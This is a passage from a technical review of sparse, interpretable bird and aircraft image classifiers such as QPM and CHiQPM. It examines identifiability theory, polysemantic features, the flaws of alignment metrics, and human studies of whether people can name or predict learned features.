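Neither the bird dataset nor the aircraft dataset, on which Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested the SLDD-Model, meets all the conditions. The bird dataset has 200 species and 5,994 training photographs, and the aircraft dataset has 100 types and 6,667 photographs.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a task. A classifier for all 200 species is a single task in the theorem's sense, and it is not sparse because it uses all 50 features. The theorem becomes relevant only if we treat each species as a separate yes-or-no task. But the real classifier computes its probabilities from all 200 scores together. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they do not fully determine the scores.

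Even on this reading, there are 200 tasks for birds and 100 for aircraft, not infinitely many. The 200 bird species can have at most 200 linearly independent sets of weights, which is more than enough for a pool of 50 features but too few to separate all 312 attributes in the bird dataset.

The last condition looks easier to meet. Lachapelle and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the probability that it fails when tasks use features at random:

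*m*(*m* − 1) × (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^*T*

Here *m* is the number of features, *p* is the probability that a task uses a given feature, and *T* is the number of tasks. With *m* = 50 and *p* = 0.1, or five features per class, the bound is about 1 in 60,000 for 200 species and about 1 in 5 for 100 aircraft types.

But real concepts do not occur at random. Every Boeing 747 has four engines and a hump behind the cockpit, while the Airbus A340 has four engines but no hump. If no class in the dataset depends on the hump without also depending on the engines, the condition fails for this pair of concepts. A network can then learn a "hump" feature that partly responds to engines, and the decision layer can compensate by changing the weight of the engine feature.

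The condition on varied weights fails for any fixed list of classes, because 200 species have at most 200 sets of weights. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example in which the features can then be mixtures of the true ones. Three tasks each depend on two of three true features, with weights (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). They construct three mixed features for which the same tasks need the weights (2, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Each task still uses just two features and makes the same predictions.

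QPM also has weights of 0 and 1, but the example's mixed solution needs weights of 2 and 4, which QPM does not allow. The example shows that the theorem gives no guarantee here, but it does not show that QPM's features are mixed. Unlike the theorem's procedure, QPM fixes the assignment of features to classes before fine-tuning and does not search for the best features and weights together.

The starting assumption that a few true features generate the labels is also doubtful if those features are meant to be the annotated attributes. The audit of the bird dataset found that a classifier given only the attributes predicts the correct species 37.5% of the time. For these datasets, the theorem is therefore a reason to expect sparsity to help, but how much it helps has to be measured.

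### Concepts that share the same classes

The main limit is that class labels determine which classes a feature should serve, but not what it should respond to in their images. Suppose 20 species all have red eyes and black wings, and no other species has either. A feature for the eye, a feature for the wing and a feature for both would then serve exactly the same classes, and more photographs of the same species would not change that.

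Training may even favour the mixture. Suppose the eye is visible in 80% of photographs of these species and the wing, independently, in 90%. A feature that responds to either one will respond in 98% of photographs, so it identifies the 20 species more reliably than a feature for one concept. A person who named it "red eye" would be wrong about every photograph in which only the wing is visible.

The assignment of features to classes is also loosely constrained. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five features from 50, more than 10,000 for each of the 200 species, and Norrenbrock and colleagues require only that no two species get the same set. Ten features would be enough for that, since they allow 252 sets of five. With 50 features, the number of ways to give every species a different set has about 1,200 digits, even if we count assignments that differ only in the numbering of the features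 as one. QPM's solver chooses among these assignments using correlations from the dense network, so the result depends heavily on what that network happened to learn, and the class labels do not tie that to human concepts either.

The Hannover group's preference for local features and the feature diversity loss both narrow the choice of features somewhat. The preference for local features, for example, discourages a feature that covers both an eye and a wing. Both methods rely on assumptions about what concepts look like, and Locatello and colleagues showed that assumptions of this kind are necessary when images are unlabelled. Neither method can separate two concepts that appear in the same place.

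Adding classes helps only if they separate the concepts. One new species with red eyes and pale wings would make the eye-and-wing feature less useful, but adding 100 species that have both of the properties the feature combines would have no effect. If the classes don't separate the concepts, someone has to label the concepts directly or inspect the features.

### Superposition and features with several meanings

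So far the network has had as many features as concepts. It can also store more concepts than it has features by giving each concept its own combination of them, which researchers call superposition. For example, two features can hold three concepts that point in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Concept present | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red eye | 1 | 0 |
| dark body | −0.5 | 0.87 |
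| slim bill | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A decision layer can detect the dark body by giving the two features weights of −0.5 and 0.87. The score is 1 if only the dark body is present and −0.5 if only one of the other concepts is present. This works well as long as few concepts appear at once. Both features are polysemantic, since each changes with more than one concept, so no single name fits either.

Norrenbrock and colleagues believe that QPM's sparse binary assignment probably prevents superposition, but that polysemantic features are still likely. The example suggests they may be right about superposition, because the layer has to subtract one feature and weight the other differently to recover the dark body, and QPM can only add features with equal weight.

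The theory leaves a gap when two features serve exactly the same classes, because every score then depends only on their sum. One feature could respond to the red eye and half of the dark body, and the other to the remaining half, and the scores would be the same as if one responded to the eye and the other to the body. QPM's penalty for redundant features makes such pairs less likely but does not prevent them.

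Polysemantic features persist because a response to the wrong thing rarely causes a classification error. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, and a photograph of a gull gives the correct class its full score of 5. If the red-eye feature also responds to something on the gull, the Bronzed Cowbird's score rises from 0 to 1, and the model still classifies the photograph correctly. The extra response can produce a tie only with a class that already shares four features with the gull, and pairs of classes that share four features are rare in QPM.

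Norrenbrock and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of training error. They say an unrelated activation increases the error noticeably only if it raises the score of a class that is already scoring high. This would explain why the red-eye feature is reliable only among similar species.

CHiQPM has more pairs of species that differ in one feature, so a false response is harmful in more cases. But these pairs are still only 0.6% of the total, and Norrenbrock and colleagues still name polysemantic features as an obstacle to measuring whether features match concepts.

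### Concepts without a word

Even a feature with a single consistent meaning may have no name. Under Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem, the recovered features are those that generate the labels sparsely, and the proof does not assume that people have words for them.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this problem is general. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart and even those that seem shared differ in detail. Their evidence comes mostly from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues write that people still do not understand the general idea behind it. In chess, researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four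 grandmasters who had all won world titles. So people can learn a concept that has no name, at least if they are already experts in the field.

Their remedy is to coin new words. They discuss a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, a single unit that tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. People who see it called "sentiment" may assume it works like the human concept, while a new label would remind them that it probably differs in ways nobody has yet described. The same caution would apply to the "red eye" feature.

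In a trial, Hewitt and colleagues taught the language model Gemma a new word for the responses that Gemma itself rates highly, without changing the rest of the model. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, and refused to give one when they asked for the opposite. On a scale up to 5, Gemma rated its "extremely good" responses 3.8 on average and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2. The difference is modest, but a person can still learn something from the examples about what the model prefers.

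The paper also answers several objections:

- Some people expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen it.
- Others want a complete map of a network's internal circuits. The reply is that biologists have mapped every neural connection of a small roundworm and still do not understand how it works.
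- A third view is that existing words are enough, because people can always write a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but they consider long descriptions too clumsy for regular use.

That concession weakens the argument as it applies to the classifiers discussed here. An expert with 50 features can describe each in a sentence, and the decision layer only adds the features up, so there is little need for short words that combine easily. Birds are also a less extreme case than Go, since people defined the species and already know how to tell most of them apart. The harder problem is checking whether a description is right.

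Having a machine write the description does not avoid this. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) had language models explain newly learned words in ordinary language, then tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt and measuring whether it had the intended effect. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that produce similar behaviour in the model. A name for an image feature could likewise pass an automatic test but mean nothing to a birdwatcher.

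## Scoring features against human annotations

A birdwatcher can go through the 50 features of one model by eye, but comparing models requires a score. The Hannover group has proposed several scores, most of which use the attribute labels in the bird dataset. Matching single features to attributes makes sense only if single features are the right units to study, and researchers disagreed about that long before these classifiers existed.

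### Single features or mixtures of features

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single units of a network, where a unit is one of the numbers a layer computes. They did the same for random weighted mixtures of units. The images for a mixture seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit, so the researchers concluded that meaning lies in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units.

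Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) checked this against human labels in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had labelled the regions showing particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they took the regions where its activation was unusually high and measured how far these overlapped with the regions labelled for each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded a threshold. They then rotated the units, as in the earlier example with the red eye and the dark body, and counted again. Rotation reduced the number of concepts that had a detector, although a rotated network can classify exactly as well as the original.

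The two results are compatible because Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye, using only the images with the highest activations. A mixture can look coherent on those images and still match no labelled concept over the whole dataset. The rotation test shows that training favours the network's own units over random mixtures, but it doesn't show that each unit has one meaning. Later research found that units often respond to several unrelated concepts, and Norrenbrock and colleagues cite three such studies to explain why they expect polysemantic features in QPM.

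Sparse classifiers also give a practical reason to score single features. QPM adds up single features with equal weights, so rotating them would change its answers, and its explanations also show single features. If the network spreads a concept over several features, the explanation will not show that concept, even if some mixture of the features matches it perfectly.

### Photographs with and without an attribute

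The first score comes from the SLDD paper. For each feature and attribute, Norrenbrock and colleagues compare the feature's average activation on training photographs with and without the attribute:

*C* = (average with the attribute − average without it) / (highest activation − lowest activation)

An attribute counts as present if the annotator was at least fairly sure of it ("probably" or "definitely"). Photographs where the annotator was guessing are left out.

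For Q-SENN, Norrenbrock and colleagues kept the top line and changed the bottom one:

*r* = (average with the attribute − average without it) / (overall average − lowest activation)

They calculate this for all 312 attributes, keep the highest value for each feature, and average these values over the model's features to get the model's alignment *r*. They divide by the average so that the measure depends less on how the activations are distributed. One photograph with an extreme activation can double the range and halve *C*, but it barely changes the average.

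Here is an invented feature with ten photographs:

| Species | Photographs | Activation in each | Red eye | Dark body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronzed Cowbird | 2 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Red-eyed Vireo | 2 | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Shiny Cowbird | 2 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Herring Gull | 4 | 0.0 | no | no |

The feature's average activation is 0.8 for the four photographs with a red eye and 0.1 for the other six, a difference of 0.7. Activations range from 0 to 1, so *C* is 0.7. The overall average activation is 0.38, so *r* is 0.7 / 0.38 = 1.84. For the dark body, the two averages are 0.65 and 0.2, which gives a *C* of 0.45 and an *r* of 1.18. The red eye is the better match, so the feature contributes 1.84 to the model's average.

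When Norrenbrock and colleagues examined an SLDD-Model with *C*, some features matched colours and others matched shapes. Annotators marked a needle-shaped bill in more than 30% of the photographs for four species, and the feature for needle-shaped bills had a weight for all four.

### Alignment and dependence

The Q-SENN paper pairs *r* with the dependence γ, a measure meant to reveal class detectors. For each photograph, γ is the largest absolute contribution of any one feature to the predicted class's score, divided by the sum of all the absolute contributions. In the earlier worked example, the red eye contributed 0.9 of the Bronzed Cowbird's 1.7, so γ was 53% for that photograph. The model's γ is the average over all photographs, and lower is better.

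Norrenbrock and colleagues report these values for ResNet-50:

| Model | *r*, birds | *r*, TravelingBirds | γ, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.4% |
| glm-saga alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 49.2% |
| SLDD-Model | 1.9 | 1.7 | 46.9% |
| Q-SENN | 2.2 | 2.1 | 30.0% |
| Q-SENN with a single round | 1.7 | 1.5 | 29.2% |
| Q-SENN with weights of any size | 3.1 | 2.8 | 46.8% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 3.0 | 2.8 | 6.1% |

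Thinning the decision layer alone leaves *r* at 1.0 because it doesn't change the features. Alignment rises only when the features are retrained under a small shared layer. Repeating the assignment of features to classes raises it further, from 1.7 to 2.2.

Making all weights the same size instead lowers *r* from 3.1 to 2.2, a larger change than the gain over the SLDD-Model, but it also makes decisions depend less on a single feature. Q-SENN is clearly worse on alignment than the version without equal weights, although Norrenbrock and colleagues present it as combining the strengths of both changes.

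That version also scores slightly higher than the concept bottleneck model, which was trained on the attribute labels. If *r* measured only how well features match attributes, the concept bottleneck model should score much higher.

### What a high *r* rewards

A little algebra shows why it doesn't. Let *p* be the share of photographs that have the attribute, and *s* the share of the feature's total activation, measured from its lowest value, that falls on those photographs. If every photograph counts as either having the attribute or not, then

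*r* = (*s* − *p*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

In the example, 40% of the photographs show a red eye and receive 84% of the activation, which again gives 1.84.

If a feature responds only to photographs with the attribute, *s* is 1 and *r* is 1/*p*. The best possible score is therefore 2 for an attribute found in half of the photographs and 20 for one found in 5%. The concept bottleneck model learned only the 112 more common attributes, so many of its features have a low maximum score however well they work. A model whose features can match any of the 312 attributes can score higher by matching rare ones.

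The formula also does not account for photographs that the feature misses, so a feature that responds to every red eye gets the same *r* as one that responds only to the red eyes of one species. A class detector can therefore get a very high *r*. Suppose an attribute appears in 5% of all photographs and in 80% of those of one species. A feature that responds only to this species has an *r* of 15.8, far above any average the group has published. The Q-SENN version with weights of any size has a high γ, which suggests more class-specific features, and this may partly explain its high *r*.

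For the same reason, a polysemantic feature, which has no single correct name, can score higher than a feature that has one. If half of a feature's activation falls on red eyes and half on webbed feet, and each appears in 5% of photographs but never in the same one, its *r* is 9.5. A feature that responds only to a property shared by 30% of photographs has an *r* of 3.3.

### How CHiQPM doubled its score

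Norrenbrock and colleagues use *r* again for CHiQPM, under the name Feature Alignment. They report how it changes on birds as they add parts of the method:

| Version of CHiQPM | *r* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without ReLU or Feature Grounding Loss | 1.9 | 84.8% |
| With ReLU | 3.0 | 85.3% |
| With ReLU and a general penalty on activations | 3.4 | 85.3% |
| With ReLU and Feature Grounding Loss | 3.8 | 85.3% |
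| The same, with three features per class | 5.3 | 85.2% |

The ReLU gives the largest gain of any single part of the method, but some of this gain is a side effect of how *r* is calculated. Suppose we add 0.5 to every activation in the ten photographs except that of one gull, which stays at 0. The feature still separates red eyes from other eyes about as well as before, since the difference is now 0.78. But the overall average rises from 0.38 to 0.83, so *r* drops from 1.84 to 0.94. A ReLU removes this kind of background activation. Norrenbrock and colleagues observe that giving all features the same fixed minimum raises the score, and that leaving out the rescaling of features also raises it but lowers accuracy.

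Reducing the features per class from five to three also raises *r* considerably. The proposed explanation is that the concept shared by a feature's classes becomes less abstract. This is plausible, since each feature then serves an average of 12 species instead of 20, and a smaller group is more likely to have something simple in common. But concentrating a feature's activation in fewer species can also raise *r* by itself. A feature that matches an attribute found in exactly the species it serves would have an *r* of 10 with 20 species and 16.7 with 12.

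The rise from 3.0 to 3.8 is better evidence, because both versions use a ReLU, the same number of features per class and the same photographs. But a general penalty on activations produces half of that rise, so some of the benefit seems to come from having fewer active features rather than anything specific to the new loss. The loss also concentrates each feature on the species it helps classify, and *r* rises if those species share an attribute, even if the feature doesn't respond to the attribute itself.

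Values from different papers are not comparable. The Q-SENN results come from whole photographs at 448 × 448 pixels, and the CHiQPM results come from photographs cropped to the bird at 224 × 224. QPM's *r* of 1.9 in the CHiQPM paper therefore doesn't show that its features are less aligned than those of Q-SENN, which scored 2.2 on the larger, uncropped photographs.

### Chance matches and wrong labels

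Because each feature is matched to the best of 312 attributes, even a meaningless feature will match something. Suppose 50 unrelated attributes each occur in 10 of 200 species, and a feature responds equally to 20 species picked at random. Each attribute has a 6.5% chance of occurring in at least three of those 20, which would give an *r* of 2.1 or more. The chance that at least one of the 50 attributes does so is 97%.

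This shows that an *r* of about 2 is hard to interpret without a baseline, though it is not an estimate for the bird dataset, where attributes are related to each other and vary between photographs of one species. The dense network's 1.0 is an unsuitable baseline because that network's features respond to some extent to most species. A better baseline would give each feature a random set of species and keep everything else the same.

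Wrong labels, by contrast, lower *r*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a red eye and a feature responds to exactly those, giving it an *r* of 10. If annotators overlook 20 of the red eyes and wrongly mark 45 of the other 900 photographs, *r* falls to 6.2, although the feature still matches red eyes perfectly. Errors of this size are realistic for the bird dataset because its annotators were crowdworkers without expertise.

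Annotation errors affect rare attributes most, because even a small error rate among the many photographs without the attribute can produce more false marks than there are correct ones. Leaving out guesses, as in the SLDD paper, should help somewhat. Comparisons between models on the same photographs are less affected, since the same errors apply to every model, but the noise makes it impossible to say how close a score of 3.8 is to the best achievable.

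Concepts that nobody annotated cause a further problem. Norrenbrock and colleagues mention that CHiQPM appears to use a distinctive pattern on the necks of black birds. If the attribute list doesn't include this pattern, a feature that follows it perfectly gets the *r* of whichever attribute happens to occur in the same species.

### Scores for class detectors

In the QPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues point out a flaw in the dependence γ. If all five of a class's features are detectors for that class, each contributes 20% of the score, so γ is as low as it can be with five features. A dense layer also gets a low γ because it spreads each decision over thousands of features.

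They replaced it with class-independence. For each feature, they sum its activation over all training photographs, again measured from its lowest value, and find the class with the largest share of that total. Class-independence is 1 minus this share, averaged over the features, so a perfect class detector would get 0. In the example with ten photographs, the Bronzed Cowbird accounts for 2.0 of the total of 3.8, or 53%, so the feature's class-independence is 47%.

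The QPM paper also introduces contrastiveness, which measures how clearly a feature is either on or off. Norrenbrock and colleagues fit two bell curves to the feature's activations and subtract their overlapping area from 1. If the curves are centred on 0.2 and 0.6 and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the overlap is about 0.05, so contrastiveness is about 0.95.

The group's results on birds, in percent, are:

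| Model | Class-independence | Contrastiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 98.0 | 74.4 |
| PIP-Net | 75.6 | 99.5 |
| SLDD-Model | 96.2 | 87.2 |
| Q-SENN | 95.5 | 93.0 |
| QPM | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| CHiQPM | 94.1 | 99.9 |

Class-independence is useful for detecting models like PIP-Net, but differences between high scores mean little. A feature that responds equally to 20 species and to nothing else has a class-independence of 1 − 1/20 = 95%. (Norrenbrock and colleagues give 90% for this case, apparently because they divide the 20 species by all 200, but their formula gives 95%.) A feature can exceed 95% only by responding to more than 20 species, for instance through weak background activation. CHiQPM's 94.1% is therefore about as good as QPM's 97.0%, and the dense network's 98.0% doesn't indicate better features.

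Contrastiveness helps a person decide whether a feature is present, but it is unrelated to what the feature responds to. PIP-Net scores 99.5%, though its features are often close to class detectors. CHiQPM's score is near-perfect largely because the ReLU sets all inactive features to exactly zero, which makes one of the two curves extremely narrow.

In the Q-SENN paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on each feature's activations and counted the features that fell into exactly two groups. About 15% of the dense network's features did, compared with 80% of Q-SENN's. For all of Q-SENN's two-group features, but almost none of the dense network's, the high-activation group contained more photographs than a single species has. The dense network's clearest on/off features are therefore class detectors, while Q-SENN's cover several species. A Q-SENN feature could still respond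 to those species for several unrelated reasons.

### Structural Grounding

QPM's main score based on human labels compares classes. For each species, Norrenbrock and colleagues list the share of its photographs in which annotators marked each of the 312 attributes. They measure how similar two species are by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the species have no attributes in common. For the two cowbirds, it is 0.97. They do the same with the species' weights in the decision layer. In QPM, this second cosine equals the number of shared features divided by five, so it is 0.8 for the cowbirds, which share four.

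Structural Grounding uses the 25 pairs of species that are most similar according to the annotators:

Structural Grounding = sum of the 25 similarities in the model / sum of the 25 similarities in the annotations

If the only pairs were the cowbirds and an invented pair with a similarity of 0.95 but only one shared feature, the score would be (0.8 + 0.2) / (0.97 + 0.95) = 52%.

The group also tried a version for ImageNet, described below. The results in percent are:

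| Model | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 34.0 | 17.9 |
| glm-saga alone | 2.5 | 10.3 |
| SLDD-Model | 29.2 | 36.9 |
| Q-SENN | 23.4 | 33.2 |
| QPM | 47.9 | 34.5 |
| CHiQPM | 75.0 | – |

If all 25 bird pairs are about as similar as the cowbirds, QPM's score of 47.9% means that a pair shares 2.3 of its five features on average, and CHiQPM's 75.0% means 3.6. No two species are allowed to share all five, so the highest possible score is about 82%, which is close to CHiQPM's.

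CHiQPM chooses the class pairs that must share four features without using the attribute labels, so the high Structural Grounding score shows that many pairs that are similar in the dense network's representation also look alike to annotators. But the constraint directly sets the quantity that Structural Grounding measures, so a large increase was likely as long as the network's measure of similarity between birds was roughly right.

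Structural Grounding depends only on the weights and the annotations, not on activations, so it doesn't measure what the features detect. QPM and CHiQPM fix their weights before fine-tuning, so the score would stay the same even if fine-tuning made every feature detect something meaningless, and the Feature Grounding Loss can't affect it. The 25 pairs also involve at most 50 of the 200 species.

ImageNet has no attribute labels, so Norrenbrock and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the names of two classes are. This worked poorly. CLIP rated "ski" and "ski mask" as similar because they share a word, and it ranked the pair "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" 828th, behind "lemon" and "yawl". The researchers used the top 1,250 pairs so that the two dogs would be included. On this version of the metric, the SLDD-Model scores higher than QPM, partly because it can give two classes nearly identical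 weights, which raises the score but makes explanations worse.

### Why the QPM paper does not score its features

Norrenbrock and colleagues deliberately did not evaluate the grounding of QPM's features. They had no dataset of every possible concept, and they argue that any model that learns its features freely is likely to learn polysemantic ones, which are hard to measure. They therefore chose qualities they could quantify more clearly. This is reasonable, but it means that QPM's good results on the other scores are no evidence that a person could name its features.

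The paper's appendix does apply *r* to one feature, in the earlier test of the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. The feature did well when the group compared only the two cowbirds, but in photographs of these species, an eye marked as red almost always belongs to a Bronzed Cowbird. A feature that recognised the species by its neck would therefore pass the same test. Comparing Bronzed Cowbirds whose eyes are visible with others whose eyes are hidden would show whether the feature responds to the red eye or recognises the species in another way.

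In their discussion of limitations, Norrenbrock and colleagues call for a reliable way to measure a feature's alignment with several concepts at once. Their later CHiQPM paper reports *r* for all features. In it, they write that the heatmaps consistently fall on the same body parts across many species, but that proper metrics for polysemantic features are still missing. They expect the problem to be worse on ImageNet, where each feature is used for about 100 classes.

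You also can't tell from an average how many features are well aligned. CHiQPM's *r* of 3.8 could come from 50 features that all score 3.8, or from 10 that score 15 and 40 that score 1. In the second case, an expert might be able to name the 10 high-scoring features but not the other 40. Publishing each feature's best attribute and score would show which case is closer to the truth, but someone would still have to check whether people recognise the concept in the images.

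## Experiments with people who are not experts

A high alignment score does not guarantee that people can recognise the concept in a feature's images. Researchers have to test this with people, and the main experiments date from 2021 to 2023. Most participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the networks they judged are now several years old.

The experiments also measure different abilities. A person might predict which image a classifier will favour without being able to name any of its features. Two people might both see that some images have something in common but describe it in different words.

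### Predicting the classifier's choice

Wong and colleagues tested whether a sparse decision layer, fitted with glm-saga, makes a classifier easier to predict. In each task, a worker saw five of the features that the classifier uses for one ImageNet class, but not the class's name. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image that activates it strongly, with its weight underneath. The worker then picked which of three photographs best matched these images. The correct answer was the photograph to which the classifier gave the highest probability for the hidden class.

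There were 1,000 tasks for each type of layer, and five workers did each task:

| Tasks | Sparse layer | Dense layer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 63.0% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Correct photograph shows the hidden class | 72.2% | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct photograph shows another class | 57.3% | 30.6% | 33.3% |

Wong and colleagues combined the answers to each task by a majority vote that gave confident answers more weight, so a single worker would probably do worse. The task was also much easier than telling two cowbirds apart, because the three photographs were far apart in the classifier's ranking. One came from the top 0.01% of test images for the hidden class, one from between the top 1% and 2%, and one from between the top 5% and 10%.

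The dense and sparse layers draw on the same 2,048 features, so the dense layer's poor result doesn't mean that its features are worse. A few features summarize a dense layer poorly, however well people understand them. With only the ten heaviest weights per class, a network of this kind was 29.0% accurate with a dense layer and 45.8% with a sparse one.

Features that detect a class also do well on this test. If one of the synthetic images looks like a Doberman, anyone will pick the photograph of a Doberman. This may partly explain why workers did better when the correct photograph showed the hidden class. The 57.3% for other photographs is better evidence that they understood the individual patterns, because recognising the class would have helped them less.

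The network was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which means it learned from images with small changes designed to mislead it. Such networks produce synthetic images that people find easier to interpret, and the paper's main illustrations also come from such a network. With the sparse layer, this network was 57.7% accurate on ImageNet and used an average of 39 features per class. The 63.0% result may therefore not apply to a standard network or to one with five features per class.

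In another experiment with this type of network, Wong and colleagues studied errors that disappear when a single feature is set to zero. Workers saw the misclassified photograph and the feature's synthetic image, without any class names. They judged that the feature's pattern was present in the photograph in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. So people can often see what activated the feature that caused the error, at least in this kind of network.

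### Telling when a feature is active

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested units one at a time and left out the decision layer. In each trial, a worker saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them judged each of the 767 units.

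The units came from nine networks, which ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters for GoogLeNet, then almost ten years old, to 89 million. Some had learned from 400 million images and others from about one million. When the examples were photographs, workers were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did slightly worse.

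Workers did worse with synthetic images than with photographs. Adversarial training made the synthetic images more helpful, which suggests that the workers in Wong and colleagues' study would have had more trouble with a standard network.

The 80% accuracy comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks using less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. Units that were easy to predict with the extreme photographs were often hard to predict with the less extreme ones.

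This matters for sparse classifiers because a feature used for 20 of 200 bird species should be active in about 10% of photographs. Nine-tenths of those photographs lie below the 99th percentile, in the range where people did badly. But the activations of QPM's features mostly fall into a high and a low group, while those of ordinary units fade gradually from strong to weak. People may therefore find it easier to tell when a QPM feature is active, but nobody has tested this.

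Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for properties that make a unit easier to predict. They found no reliable link with how rarely the unit is active or how concentrated its activation is in one part of the image. The Hannover group aims for both rare and concentrated activation in its features. Zimmermann's result comes from ordinary networks, but it is a reason not to treat either property as a substitute for testing with people.

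A perfect score in this test wouldn't mean that a feature has a name. A class detector for Dobermans would pass easily, since all nine strong examples would show Dobermans. A polysemantic feature could pass too. If some examples show red eyes and the others show webbed feet, a worker only has to notice that the new photograph resembles one of the groups.

### Judging similarity as the model does

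Prototype models explain a decision by pointing to similar-looking image parts, so they seem to avoid the need to name features. This works only if the parts a model matches also look similar to people. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE* for two such models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, as part of a series of 19 studies with 50 participants each. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the part of a bird photograph that the model had matched with it.

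For ProtoTree, the correlation between the participants' ratings and the model's scores was practically zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship, but the p-values they report, 0.49 and 0.12, correspond to only about ten data points per test, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people judge the model's answers. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct species, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The species names were hidden so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of birds. The study included two methods based on heatmaps: Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that influenced an ordinary network, and BagNet, a network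 that adds up evidence from small patches.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly. When the model was wrong, participants picked the correct species 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Participants thus believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that people understood the model.

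The BagNet result is relevant to QPM because both models add up evidence. BagNet always predicts the species whose heatmap has the highest total, but when that prediction was correct, participants identified it only 50.4% of the time. A simple rule for adding up evidence doesn't help people much if they can't read the amounts from the pictures. For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues also compared participants' confidence with standard measures of how well a heatmap falls on the object and found almost no correlation.

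*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues against HIVE that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that some parts of an explanation make sense only together with the others. It also criticises HIVE for hiding the model's activation values and for showing prototypes separately for each class, which is not how many of these models work. These objections are serious for the tasks in the table, because participants had less information than the model uses. They are less serious for the similarity ratings, because participants could have copied the model's scores if they had seen them.

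### Describing a feature in words

Only one of these experiments asked people what a feature responds to. Wong and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 and picked pairs of ImageNet classes that share a feature, such as marimba and ice lolly. Workers saw the three photographs from each class that activate the feature most, with the class names. They said whether all six had a prominent pattern in common, described it in a few words, and marked whether it belonged to the object or to its surroundings. Using two classes is better than using one, because two photographs of marimbas have many things in common that are unrelated to the feature.

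Workers found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one, and they mostly described colour and shape. But this task has no correct answer and no chance level, so a worker who sees "bright stripes" in six random photographs counts as a success. Wong and colleagues decided by majority vote whether a pattern was present, but the workers did not have to use the same word for it.

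Wong and colleagues checked a few descriptions by editing photographs. Workers had described one feature of the class "ballplayer" as a chain-link fence and one of "snorkel" as water. When the researchers added a fence or water to photographs of other things, the sparse classifier changed its answer to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". This is good evidence for a description, because it shows that people can use it to predict the classifier's answer on a new image. However, the test covered only selected examples, and both patterns are large parts of the background, which are easier to edit than a small detail such as a cowbird's eye.

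### How many concepts people can use

The Hannover group bases its limit of five features per class on Miller's work on short-term memory, which did not involve image classifiers. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, tested the effect of the number of concepts more directly, with 125 participants. In three groups, each participant saw ten photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, with a list of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts depending on the group, and ticked those present. A program used the ticks to calculate scores for four classes, and the participant then guessed which class the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

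| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's class guessed (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

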